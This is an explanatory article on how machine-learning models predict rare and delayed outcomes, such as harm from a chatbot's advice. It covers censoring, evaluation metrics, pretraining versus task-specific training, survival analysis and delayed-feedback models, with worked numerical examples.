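# How models learn about outcomes that are rare and delayed in training data

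## What makes an outcome rare and delayed?

A machine-learning model learns to predict an outcome from past cases in which someone recorded whether the outcome occurred. For some outcomes, there are few such cases and they arrive late. A cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. Harm from an AI system's advice can also be rare and delayed. For example, a chatbot might advise many people about medication, debt or marriage, and a few might come to harm three or five years later because they followed the advice. The developer would like to know which advice causes harm, ideally before the chatbot gives it to anyone else.

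There are two obvious ways to build a model that could predict which users will come to harm. One is to train directly on the outcome, using data from users who came to harm and users who did not. The other is to start from a model already trained on broad data, such as millions of medical records or a large body of text, and use the internal features it learned, called its pretrained representation. Which approach better predicts rare and delayed outcomes is partly an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from medicine and other fields where researchers faced the problem long before chatbot developers did.

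The chatbot case is realistic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. About 75% of that group later reported following the advice, and the figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. Only 0.09% of the model's replies were potentially harmful, and 22 participants would have seen at least one if the researchers had not filtered them out. The follow-up survey came two to three weeks after the conversation, which is long enough to find out whether someone took the advice but too soon to know how a change of career turned out.

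### Few events, late labels

Rarity and delay are problems that can occur separately. An outcome is rare when it has a low base rate, meaning it occurs in a small share of cases within a stated period. It is delayed when the label, the record of what happened, arrives long after the action.

Signs of crisis in a conversation are rare but not delayed, because the evidence is in the text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users send messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% send messages with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Such low rates are hard to measure, because a small change in method makes a large difference to the figure.

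Well-being a year later, by contrast, is delayed but not rare. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas, and followed up after an average of 12 months. Everyone who answered the follow-up has a well-being score, but only 439 people answered, so the study lost 63% of its labels during the wait. The people who dropped out may not have been doing as well as those who stayed.

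The standard cautionary example of a rare and delayed outcome involves diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from 1940 to prevent miscarriage. Studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work. Researchers did not link it until 1971 to clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the cervix and vagina, in the daughters of women who had taken it. About 1 in 1,000 of those daughters developed the cancer. By 1971, an estimated 5 to 10 million Americans, mothers and children together, had been exposed to DES.

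That discovery involved some luck. The daughters' risk was about 40 times that of other women, which puts the ordinary risk near 1 in 40,000, and a cluster of such a rare cancer probably stands out. Harm from an AI adviser would more likely take the form of a divorce, a debt or a depression, which are already common, so extra cases would probably be harder to notice.

### One hundred harms among 100,000 users

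An AI adviser might have 100,000 users, 100 of whom will come to harm over the next five years. The base rate is 0.1%, about the same as for DES daughters. In the first case, the harms are spread evenly, at 20 a year.

After one year, the developer can see about 20 harmed users. The other 99,980 look fine, but 80 of them will be harmed later. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ends before the outcome occurs, so we know only that it had not happened yet. Those 80 users are a negligible share of the apparently unharmed, but they are 80% of the people the model needs to learn about.

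A count of 20 events gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, sets out the usual way to measure this uncertainty in official mortality statistics. Infrequent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which a count of D events has a standard error of √D, and therefore a relative standard error of 100/√D per cent. That is about 22% for 20 events and 10% for 100. For the first year's 20 harms, the paper's method for small counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 31, which becomes 61 to 154 over five years if the even rate holds.

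Through data year 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. Since 2023 the minimum has been 10, with a further test on the width of the confidence interval. The developer's 20 harms would just have met the old minimum for a single overall rate, but a predictive model has to estimate how the risk varies by user and by kind of advice. If the 20 harms were split equally among four kinds of advice, each kind would have five, and its rate would have a relative standard error of 45%.

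Suppose instead that the harm takes at least three years to appear. All 100 cases fall in the fourth and fifth years, and the first year shows none. For a count of zero, the same method gives an upper limit of 3.7 events. An analyst who assumed an even rate would therefore report that no more than about 18 users will come to harm in five years, when the true number is 100. Adding more users would not fix this error. A million users with the same latency would also show no harm in the first year, and the analyst's upper limit on the rate of harm would be ten times lower.

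The table sets these cases beside a common harm that affects 10,000 of the 100,000 users.

| Harm over five years | Cases visible after one year | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Common (10,000), all within the first year | 10,000 | 1% |
| Common (10,000), spread evenly | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| Rare (100), all within the first year | 100 | 10% |
| Rare (100), spread evenly | 20 | 22% |
| Rare (100), none before year three | 0 | undefined |

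Spreading the harm over five years multiplies the error by about 2.2, whether the harm is common or rare. The increase is hardly noticeable for a common harm, but it leaves almost no precision in the estimate for a rare one, which was imprecise to begin with. *MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023), a paper on predicting diagnoses from medical records, makes the same point that long time horizons bring heavy censoring, which shrinks training sets that were already too small and makes it easier for a model to fit noise.

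The usual remedies are also hard to combine. Researchers can study a rare but prompt outcome by recruiting more people, and a common but late one by following a few hundred people for a long time, but an outcome that is both rare and late requires following a very large group for years. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached again would include about 0.4 victims on average. The 2,302 people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues would include about two, if someone followed them all for five years. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that controlled studies of people and chatbots typically last weeks. By the time five-year labels arrive, the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model that gave the advice.

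### Scoring a predictor when almost nobody comes to harm

A model that predicts "no harm" for all 100,000 users is 99.9% accurate but useless, because it finds no victims. A model that does find victims will usually have lower accuracy.

*Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* describes a model that looks for protein deposits in the heart. It caught 89% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly cleared 96.2% of those who did not (its specificity). In the AI adviser example, a model with the same rates would catch 89 of the 100 victims and wrongly flag about 3,800 of the 99,900 other users. Its accuracy would be 96.2%, compared with 99.9% for a model that never flags anyone, so choosing by accuracy would favor the model that catches no victims.

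In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better on it than one that outputs the correct probabilities. Accuracy is improper at almost every threshold a doctor would want to use. They recommend instead reporting discrimination, calibration, a measure of clinical utility that weighs the harm of false alarms against that of missed cases, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. Precision is also improper and is not on their list, but it is still worth knowing when outcomes are rare because it shows what share of the alarms are false.

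Discrimination is how well a model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, also known as the concordance or C statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. This probability has the same meaning at any base rate, so *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common warning that AUROC makes a model look better than it is when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling it misleading. They are right about the definition, but the practical concern is real. With an AUROC of 0.9, the average victim among the 100,000 users still has about 9,990 unharmed users ranked above them.

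This problem shows up in precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the outcome. The heart model's precision was 24% in a data set where about 1% of patients had the disease. For the AI adviser, at a tenth of that base rate, it would be about 2.3%. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. They scored 11 teams on a test with 100 normal images for each cancerous one. Several entries were good at separating cancerous images from normal ones, but most had low precision at the threshold that caught 90% of cancers.

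Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ovarian tumour surgery, where a decision threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. The AI adviser would raise about 43 false alarms for each victim it found. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers a follow-up message, but not if it cuts the user off from medical advice.

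Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can rank people well and still be badly wrong about how much risk they face. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* describes a model that estimated the risk of a leaking aortic valve from heart tracings. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.73, but its average predicted risk was 37%, when 1.5% of the patients had the condition. AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC. Good calibration on average is not enough either, since predicting 0.1% for every user of the AI adviser would match the overall rate exactly without distinguishing higher-risk users from the rest.

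Delay distorts evaluation as well as training. Suppose the developer tests the 89-out-of-100 model after one year. Only about 18 of the 89 people it correctly flagged have been harmed by then, so the other 71 count as false alarms. Measured precision is under 0.5%, a fifth of the true figure. A model with perfectly calibrated five-year risks would appear to overstate them fivefold. A developer who treated the one-year labels as final could easily discard the better model.

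### From scratch, from broad data, or both

Pretraining trains a model on broad data before any training on the outcome of interest. Task-specific training fits a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to labelled examples of one outcome. Most real systems combine the two.

In their work on MOTOR, Steinberg and colleagues compared the main options on a single architecture. They pretrained a neural network on up to 55 million patient records to predict the time until thousands of different medical events, leaving out the diagnoses they planned to test it on, such as lupus and pancreatic cancer. They then adapted it to each of those diagnoses in two ways. With a linear probe, they froze the network and fitted only a small set of new weights that turn its features into a prediction. With fine-tuning, they let all of the network's weights change. For comparison, they also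 trained the same architecture from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the target disease. Any gap between this last model and the fine-tuned one comes from pretraining, since little else differs.

Fine-tuning combines pretraining with task-specific training, but some pretrained models can be used without the second step. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2026) tested two such models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, which predict from labelled examples given as input, with no change to their weights. On records from an emergency department, these two had the best average ranks by a score that counts rare classes as heavily as common ones. On intensive-care records, XGBoost, which builds decision trees from the task's own data, did best, so no method won on both datasets. The comparison tells us much more about rarity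 than about delay, because outcomes such as length of stay or where a patient goes next become known quickly.

Models described as "pretrained" can also differ greatly in how closely their broad training data resemble the target. MOTOR learned from the timing of medical events before predicting the timing of other medical events, while TabPFN learned from synthetic tables that don't describe patients.

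None of these methods supplies the missing labels. A linear probe needs fewer examples of harmed users than a network trained from scratch, but it still needs some. If the AI adviser's harms take three years to appear, there are no positive examples to fit in the first year, however good the features are.

Delayed outcomes are a particular problem for reward models, which score an AI system's outputs or actions so that developers can use the scores to train that system. Reward models can be trained with the same methods as any other predictor, but they usually learn from judgements that people make soon after reading a reply. Mitchell and colleagues say that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models take only these immediate preferences into account. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, describes one-off preference tests as a strong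 signal of how good a reply seems at the time but a weak signal of its delayed consequences. When a diagnostic model misses a slow disease, the error affects the patients it misses, whereas a reward model's errors also change how another system behaves. If a reward model gives high scores to advice that causes harm only in the fourth year, the system it trains will learn to give more of that advice, and the harm will not appear in the labels for the first three years.

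## Why should features learned from common events help with rare ones?

Twenty harmed users are too few to show which of a thousand facts about a user matter. The argument for pretraining is that many outcomes may depend on the same few properties of a case. Someone's age, income and state of mind probably affect whether they complain, fall into debt or get divorced. If a model can learn those shared properties from common outcomes, the developer only needs the data on harmed users to estimate how much weight to give each property.

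### Ten weights instead of a thousand

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked this out for linear regression. Each case has d inputs, and every outcome depends on the same k combinations of those inputs, where k is much smaller than d. Their method first estimates the k combinations from N cases spread over many common outcomes. It then freezes them and fits k weights to n cases of the new outcome, which makes the last step a linear probe. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error compared with the best possible model is at most about

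dk/N + k/n

in units of the noise variance. The term dk/N is the cost of learning the representation, and k/n is the cost of fitting the new task. Training on the new outcome alone costs about d/n. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, reached a similar bound at about the same time, with k² in place of k in the representation term.

Suppose d is 1,000, k is 10 and the developer has 50 events. Training from scratch gives an error of 1,000/50, or 20. If the predictable part of the outcome varies about as much as the noise, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of only 1, so the model trained from scratch does worse than that. With pretraining, the error from learning the new task is 10/50, or 0.2. Learning the representation from a million cases of common outcomes would add 0.01 under the bound by Du and colleagues, or 0.1 under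 the other one. Training from scratch would need 5,000 events to reach an error of 0.2. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means 5 million users instead of 50,000.

The 0.2 is only a rough guide, because putting the number of events in place of n is a heuristic. In both theorems n counts all cases, and the outcome is a continuous quantity, so a typical case is about as informative as any other. When the outcome is a rare yes or no, there is a good reason to count events instead. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the error in the estimated weights then shrinks with the square root of the number of events, however many other cases there are. That proof does not cover features learned in an earlier step. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) does cover logistic regression on learned features, but its n again counts all cases.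 Its bound for the new task falls from about √(d/n) to √(k/n), which with these numbers is a tenfold improvement rather than a hundredfold one.

### When pretraining drops the feature that matters

The bounds hold only if the common outcomes together depend on all k features, a condition called task diversity. The paper on linear representations gives the extreme case, in which the pretraining tasks use only k − 1 of the features. Their data then contain no information about the remaining feature, so no algorithm can recover it.

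*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* gives a general definition of task diversity, which compares the average error a flawed representation causes over the pretraining tasks with the worst error it can cause on any possible new task. The tasks are diverse if the worst-case error is at most the average error divided by a number ν, plus a small constant. The bound also divides its representation term by ν, so halving ν doubles that term. A feature that barely affects the common outcomes makes ν small, so it is learnable in principle, but only with a great deal of pretraining data.

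For the AI adviser, nine of the ten features might matter for common outcomes too. The tenth might be whether the user takes a medicine that reacts badly with a supplement the chatbot often recommends. If no common outcome depends on this feature, keeping it doesn't reduce the pretraining error, and a model with limited capacity may discard it. Suppose the ten features contribute equally to the harm. A linear probe on the other nine has an error of 9/50, or 0.18, plus about 0.1 for the missing feature. More events will reduce the 0.18 but not the 0.1. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) calls this fixed part leakage, and points out that fine-tuning may reduce it by changing the features. But fine-tuning would have to find the missing feature from the same 50 events.

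A rare outcome can depend on features that also help predict common ones. A rare cancer, for example, may depend on age and smoking, which matter for many common diseases. This is one reason to expect pretraining to work well on medical records, though the benefit depends on how often those features were useful during pretraining.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" occurred together in the text used to train three language models. They then tested whether a linear map could reproduce the model's own step from the first word to the second. It did so almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation occurred together on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It also did so for some rarer relations.

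*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that networks of limited width learn whichever features reduce the loss most. How much a feature reduces the loss depends on its complexity as well as its frequency, so a simple feature of a rare task can take priority over a complicated feature of a common one. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that language models learn rare tokens much later in training than common ones. Larger models trained for longer therefore probably miss fewer of the features needed to predict a rare outcome.

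A linear probe may be unable to use a feature even if it survives pretraining. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) pretrained a network on card transactions, without fraud labels, to turn each transaction into 16 numbers. In one set of 2 million synthetic transactions, 0.13% were fraudulent. The paper scored predictors by AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.0013. A linear probe on the 16 numbers scored 0.008, while boosted decision trees on the same numbers scored 0.508, so the numbers contained most of the information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not use. The trees had about 1,800 frauds to learn from, and a developer with 50 events might not be able to fit such trees. CatBoost, a tree method trained directly on the transactions and their labels, scored higher still.

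When a feature is present and easy to read, a few events can be enough to train a useful probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes trained on the internal activations of language models to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of a balanced sample raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. The test was favourable because it included only cases where the language model could already give the right answer.

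### The case for training on the outcome itself

Much of pretraining's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with a model that has 1,000 free weights, which no competent statistician would fit to 50 events. A statistician would instead choose perhaps 12 inputs, using what doctors or debt counsellors already know about the harm. If those inputs cover everything that matters, the error is 12/50, or 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the probe that lacks the tenth feature. By the same arithmetic, the 12-input model has a lower error than that probe whenever there are more than 30 events, while the 1,000-weight model would need about 9,900.

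Expert-chosen features are also hard to beat in practice. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 28 models on 25 data sets of molecular properties. The baseline was a classical fingerprint that counts small groups of atoms according to fixed rules. Only one neural model, CheMeleon, did better than the fingerprint, and further tests on other data found no definite advantage for either one.

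*Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026) reports a similar result. A tree model had an AUROC of 0.9245 with features designed by experts, 0.8644 with pretrained features alone, and 0.9205 with both, so the pretrained features added nothing. They did help in *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026), where adding them to a molecular fingerprint raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.830. The gain appeared after the researchers cut the pretrained representation to 32 dimensions, which may have helped because each extra feature gives the model more to fit.

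Pretraining can also hurt performance on the new task, which researchers call negative transfer. The new model starts near features that suited the old task, and a few events may not be enough to move it away. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) shows that when the new model has more weights than training examples, poor pretrained models can make the result worse than ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks every weight towards zero and uses no pretraining.

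*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) finds that whether transferred features help depends on how much the two tasks have in common, how much data the pretraining used and how noisy that data was. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites several cases where a better pretraining score didn't improve results on the later task or made them worse. A developer with 50 rare events might not notice that transfer had made results worse. Holding back ten of them for testing would leave 40 for training and give only a very noisy comparison.

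### Frozen, fine-tuned and from-scratch models on long-tailed data

Many experiments compare these options on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. All the labels are available from the start, so these experiments test the effect of rarity but not of delay. An early paper, *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021), found that imbalance in the pretraining data harmed features learned without labels less than features learned with labels. More recent work mostly starts from large pretrained models and examines how much of them to change.

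Shi, Wei and Li (2025) tested CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, in *LIFT+*. On ImageNet-LT, a data set of 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, training only a new classifier on top of frozen CLIP features gave 73.6% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model gave 71.6%. On Places-LT, a set of scenes, the figures were 48.4% and 46.6%. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. It distorted the features of rare classes, so the features of new images no longer resembled those of the few training images from the same class.

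Shi and colleagues got their best results by changing a small part of the network. Their full method, which also includes other improvements, reaches 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet-LT while training less than 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning. *Beyond Scarcity* (2026) also found that adapting the network helped on ImageNet-LT. The two versions it compared started from the same model and differed only in whether the network beneath the classifier could change. Freezing the whole network is therefore not always the safest choice for rare classes, but the changes may need to be small.

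The table compares this kind of light fine-tuning with training from scratch. The first two rows come from Shi and colleagues and show accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images. The other three come from *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) and show accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Data | From scratch | Pretrained and lightly fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
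| ImageNet-LT (everyday objects) | 41.0% | 71.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 74.8% | 80.8% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Blood cells | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 24.6% | 20.8% |

The 31-point gain on ImageNet-LT is probably a poor guide to truly rare outcomes. Given only the class names and no training images, CLIP already beat most of the models trained from scratch. It had evidently learned about these classes in pretraining, so they were rare only in the new data set. Without further training, CLIP does badly on iNaturalist's 8,142 species, and the gain there was 6 points. On chest X-rays, which look very different from ordinary photographs, the pretrained model did worse than the one trained from scratch. Chen and Su used a smaller network of a different design for training from scratch, so pretraining is not the only difference between the models in these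 three comparisons.

The training loss also made a large difference on the chest X-rays. With an ordinary loss, the pretrained model had 0% accuracy on the rarest classes. Correcting the loss for class frequency raised accuracy to 11.3%, and reading the features from the second-to-last layer raised it to 14.2%. The last layer had apparently lost some of the information useful for recognizing rare classes.

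Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, found a related problem in models pretrained on gene activity in single cells. They fine-tuned three such models to identify cell types, using six losses. Some rare types remained linearly separable in the features, yet the trained classifiers missed them under every loss. Among the other rare types, those with the fewest training cells gained most from a change of loss. The absolute number of cells predicted this gain, but a type's share of the data did not, which fits the practice of counting events. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning vision-language models sometimes made them perform worse on rare classes.

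The number of events fine-tuning needs will vary by task. *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode* (2025) gives one estimate, for predicting which small proteins kill bacteria. With 20 labelled examples, half of them positive, fine-tuning scored up to 0.14 AUROC lower than a linear probe on frozen features. With 100 examples, half of them positive, it matched the probe, and on the full data it did best. Those two samples were balanced, and fine-tuning might need more events to match the probe when only 50 of 50,000 users are harmed, given how much it hurt performance on rare classes in the image experiments.

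## How can a model learn from outcomes that have not happened yet?

The developer of the AI adviser has to train a model before every user's final label has arrived.

Suppose half of the 100,000 users joined five years ago and half joined one year ago. Suppose also that 0.1% of users are harmed within five years of joining, at an even rate over that time. The older half then contains 50 harmed users, and the newer half contains 10 so far.

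### What happens if unfinished cases count as negative, or not at all

The simplest approach is to label everyone without recorded harm as unharmed. That gives 60 harms among 100,000 users, or 0.06%, which is too low. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) describes the same bias in estimates of how many people buy something after clicking on an advert, since some people counted as non-buyers will buy later.

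The developer could instead drop the unharmed users whose five years are not yet up. That leaves 60 harms among 50,010 users, or 0.12%. This rate is too high because the data still include the ten newer users who came to harm but not the 49,990 who have not yet been harmed. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains that excluding censored cases leaves a sample with too many early events.

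These errors get much worse when a model compares kinds of advice. Suppose only the newer users received advice about supplements, which carries the same risk as the older advice. If unfinished cases count as negative, the supplement advice looks five times safer (0.02% against 0.1%). If the model drops those cases, the only recipients left are people who were harmed, so the advice looks certain to cause harm.

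More data does not remove the bias. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, simulated a problem in which negative labels arrived sooner than positive ones. By 6,400 examples, classifiers trained in either of these ways had levelled off at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above that of the best linear classifier. Two methods that corrected for the delay matched the best linear classifier's error rate.

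The developer could avoid the bias by dropping all the newer users, including the harmed ones. The estimate would then be right, at 50 in 50,000, but the developer would lose ten of the 60 events and all the evidence about supplements.

### The censored likelihood

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, can use every case for as long as someone observed it. Let T be the time at which a user comes to harm. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is later than t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which harm occurs at time t among users who have not yet come to harm. If f(t) is the probability density of T, then h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Since f(t) is also the speed at which S(t) falls, the hazard equals minus the slope of log S(t), and integrating gives

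S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

A constant hazard of 0.0002 a year, for example, gives S(5) = exp(−0.001), which is a five-year risk of almost exactly 0.1%.

Fitting a model means choosing the hazard that makes the observed data most probable. A user who came to harm at time t contributes the density at that time, f(t) = h(t)S(t). A user who was still unharmed when observation ended at time t contributes S(t), the probability of getting at least that far. Let δ be 1 for a harmed user and 0 for a censored one. Each user then contributes h(t) raised to the power δ, times S(t), and the logarithm of the whole likelihood is

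Σ [δᵢ log h(tᵢ) − ∫₀^tᵢ h(u) du]

*One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this expression to pretrain a model on medical records.

The older users supply about 250,000 years of observation and the newer ones about 50,000. For a constant hazard λ, the log-likelihood is therefore 60 log λ − 300,000λ, where 60 is the total number of events. It is highest at λ = 60/300,000, or 0.0002 a year, which is the true rate.

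The likelihood omits the probability that observation ended when it did. This is valid only if censoring is uninformative, meaning that among users with the same recorded features, when observation ends is independent of when harm would have occurred. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) cites a 1975 proof that the data cannot determine the survival probabilities without this assumption.

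A fixed end date for a study usually satisfies the assumption, but users who choose to leave may violate it. Someone whose debts are mounting because of the chatbot's advice might delete their account shortly before the harm becomes visible. If half of the harmed users did this, the estimated hazard would be about half the true one. The developer could not detect this error from the records alone and would have to trace some of the people who left.

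### Cox, piecewise exponential and discrete-time models

A constant hazard that is the same for everyone is no use for telling users apart. The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972, gives a user with features x the hazard

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(β·x)

The baseline h₀(t) can have any shape but is the same for everyone. The features multiply it by a factor that doesn't change over time, so a kind of advice that triples the hazard in the first year also triples it in the tenth.

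Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing the baseline. Given that one user is harmed at a particular moment, the probability that it is user i is exp(β·xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(β·xⱼ) over everyone who was still under observation and unharmed just before. The baseline multiplies every term, so it cancels. If three users remain and one has three times the hazard of each of the others, the probability that she is the one harmed is 3/5. The product of these probabilities over all the events is the partial likelihood, and the estimate of β is the value that maximises it. Censored users count in the denominators until they leave observation.

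The Cox model has few weights to fit, which suits small data sets. *SurvICL* (Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) found that no earlier method beat the Cox model on the small data sets in its benchmark, although the paper's own pretrained model did. The Cox model is less suited to delayed harms because it assumes that the ratio between two cases' risks stays constant over time. If bad medical advice does its damage in weeks and bad career advice takes years, no single ratio describes the difference between them. The partial likelihood also gives only relative risks. To predict an absolute risk, the developer has to estimate the baseline as well, and the data show it only for the period over which outcomes were tracked.

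A piecewise exponential model divides time into pieces and gives each piece its own constant hazard, λₚ. Survival is then exp(−Σ λₚuₚ), where uₚ is the time spent in piece p. Without features, the estimated hazard for each piece is the number of events in it divided by the years of observation in it. In the first example, all 100 cases of the slow harm fall in the fourth and fifth years, so the estimated hazard is zero for three years and then 100/200,000, or 0.0005 per year, for two. Steinberg and colleagues use this likelihood in MOTOR, where a neural network sets the hazard for each piece.

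After one year of observation, the later pieces contain no data. Their hazards don't affect the likelihood, so any prediction for the fourth year comes from an assumption.

Discrete-time models turn the problem into ordinary classification. The hazard hₖ is the probability that harm occurs in year k if it has not occurred before, and the probability of surviving k years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ). The training data has one row for each year that each user is at risk. Someone who came to harm in the third year has the labels no, no and yes, while someone censored after two full years has no and no. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can then fit these rows.

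Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict directly whether the event happens by a given time. For a five-year horizon, this brings back the bias from dropping cases, because the five-year outcome is already known for the ten newer users who came to harm but not for the other newer users. They correct for this by weighting each harm by the chance that a user still under observation when it occurred would also be under observation at five years. Only half of the users have been observed for five years, so the 20 first-year harms get a weight of one half. The 40 later harms, all among older users, keep a weight of one. The weighted total is 50 harms, compared with 49,950 unharmed older users, so the estimate is again 0.1%.

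The best version seems to depend on the classifier. When Kim and colleagues tested 54 data sets with features recorded only at the start, TabPFN did best with yearly hazards, and MITRA, another pretrained model, did best with the direct question. Training the classifier to pick the interval in which the event would fall consistently worked worst.

### When most cases will never have the outcome

If the hazard stayed constant forever, every user would eventually be harmed. This describes an AI adviser poorly, since most users will probably never be harmed. A user who has not been harmed yet may never be, or may be harmed later, and the two cases look the same until the harm occurs.

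Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) fits two models together. One predicts the probability p that a click will ever lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. The other predicts how long the conversion takes, using an exponential distribution with rate r and so an average delay of 1/r. Both p and r depend on the features of the user and the advert.

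A conversion after a delay of d contributes p·r·exp(−rd) to the likelihood. A click that is still silent after time e will either never convert, with probability 1 − p, or will convert later, with probability p·exp(−re). Its contribution is therefore

1 − p + p exp(−re)

Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and the delay is exponentially distributed with an average of five days. If a click has not led to a purchase after e days, the chance that it still will is p exp(−re) / (1 − p + p exp(−re)), where p = 0.1 and r = 1/5 per day. That chance is 8.3% after one day, only slightly below the initial 10%. After 30 days it is 0.03%, so the click is nearly equivalent to a confirmed negative.

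Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a model of this kind by repeating two steps until the results stabilize. They first use the current p and delay curve to calculate the probability that each click that has not yet converted will do so later. They then refit both models with those probabilities as fractional labels. Real delays are often periodic and vary between users, so they replaced the exponential curve with a flexible one, which improved predictions on real advertising data.

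Advertising is a favourable case because the wait is short. Safari and colleagues assume that almost every conversion happens within a fixed window, which was 30 days in their data. Advertisers can therefore see nearly the whole delay curve after a month. For a harm that takes 20 years to appear, the developer would have to guess most of the curve.

### One year of data and a fourfold difference in harm

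Two hypothetical versions of the AI adviser each have 100,000 users who joined at the same time. In version A, 2% of users will eventually come to harm, at a rate of 0.05 a year, which means an average delay of 20 years. In version B, only 0.5% will, at a rate of 0.2 a year, which means an average delay of five years. The expected number of harms in the first e years is 100,000 × p × (1 − exp(−re)), where p is the fraction of users who will eventually come to harm and r is the yearly rate at which harm occurs among them.

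| Years of follow-up | Version A: p = 2%, r = 0.05 | Version B: p = 0.5%, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 91 |
| 3 | 279 | 226 |
| 5 | 442 | 316 |
| 10 | 787 | 432 |
| 20 | 1,264 | 491 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 500 |

After a year, the two versions differ by seven harms, less than the standard error of either count, which is about ten. The difference is small because p(1 − exp(−re)) is close to p × r × e when re is small. Both versions have p × r = 0.001, so they start at the same rate of 100 harms a year. Early data therefore give an estimate of p × r but little information about either p or r alone.

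With enough users, the difference between 98 and 91 would become detectable, but raising p in version B to 0.54% would make the counts equal. The versions would then differ only in timing within the year, with the average first-year harm coming about four and a half days earlier in B. About 2,100 harms, or 2.2 million users, would be needed to make that difference twice its standard error. This calculation assumes that the delays are exactly exponential. If the delay curve could have any shape, no number of users would be enough, because a large group of harms could all occur after the first year.

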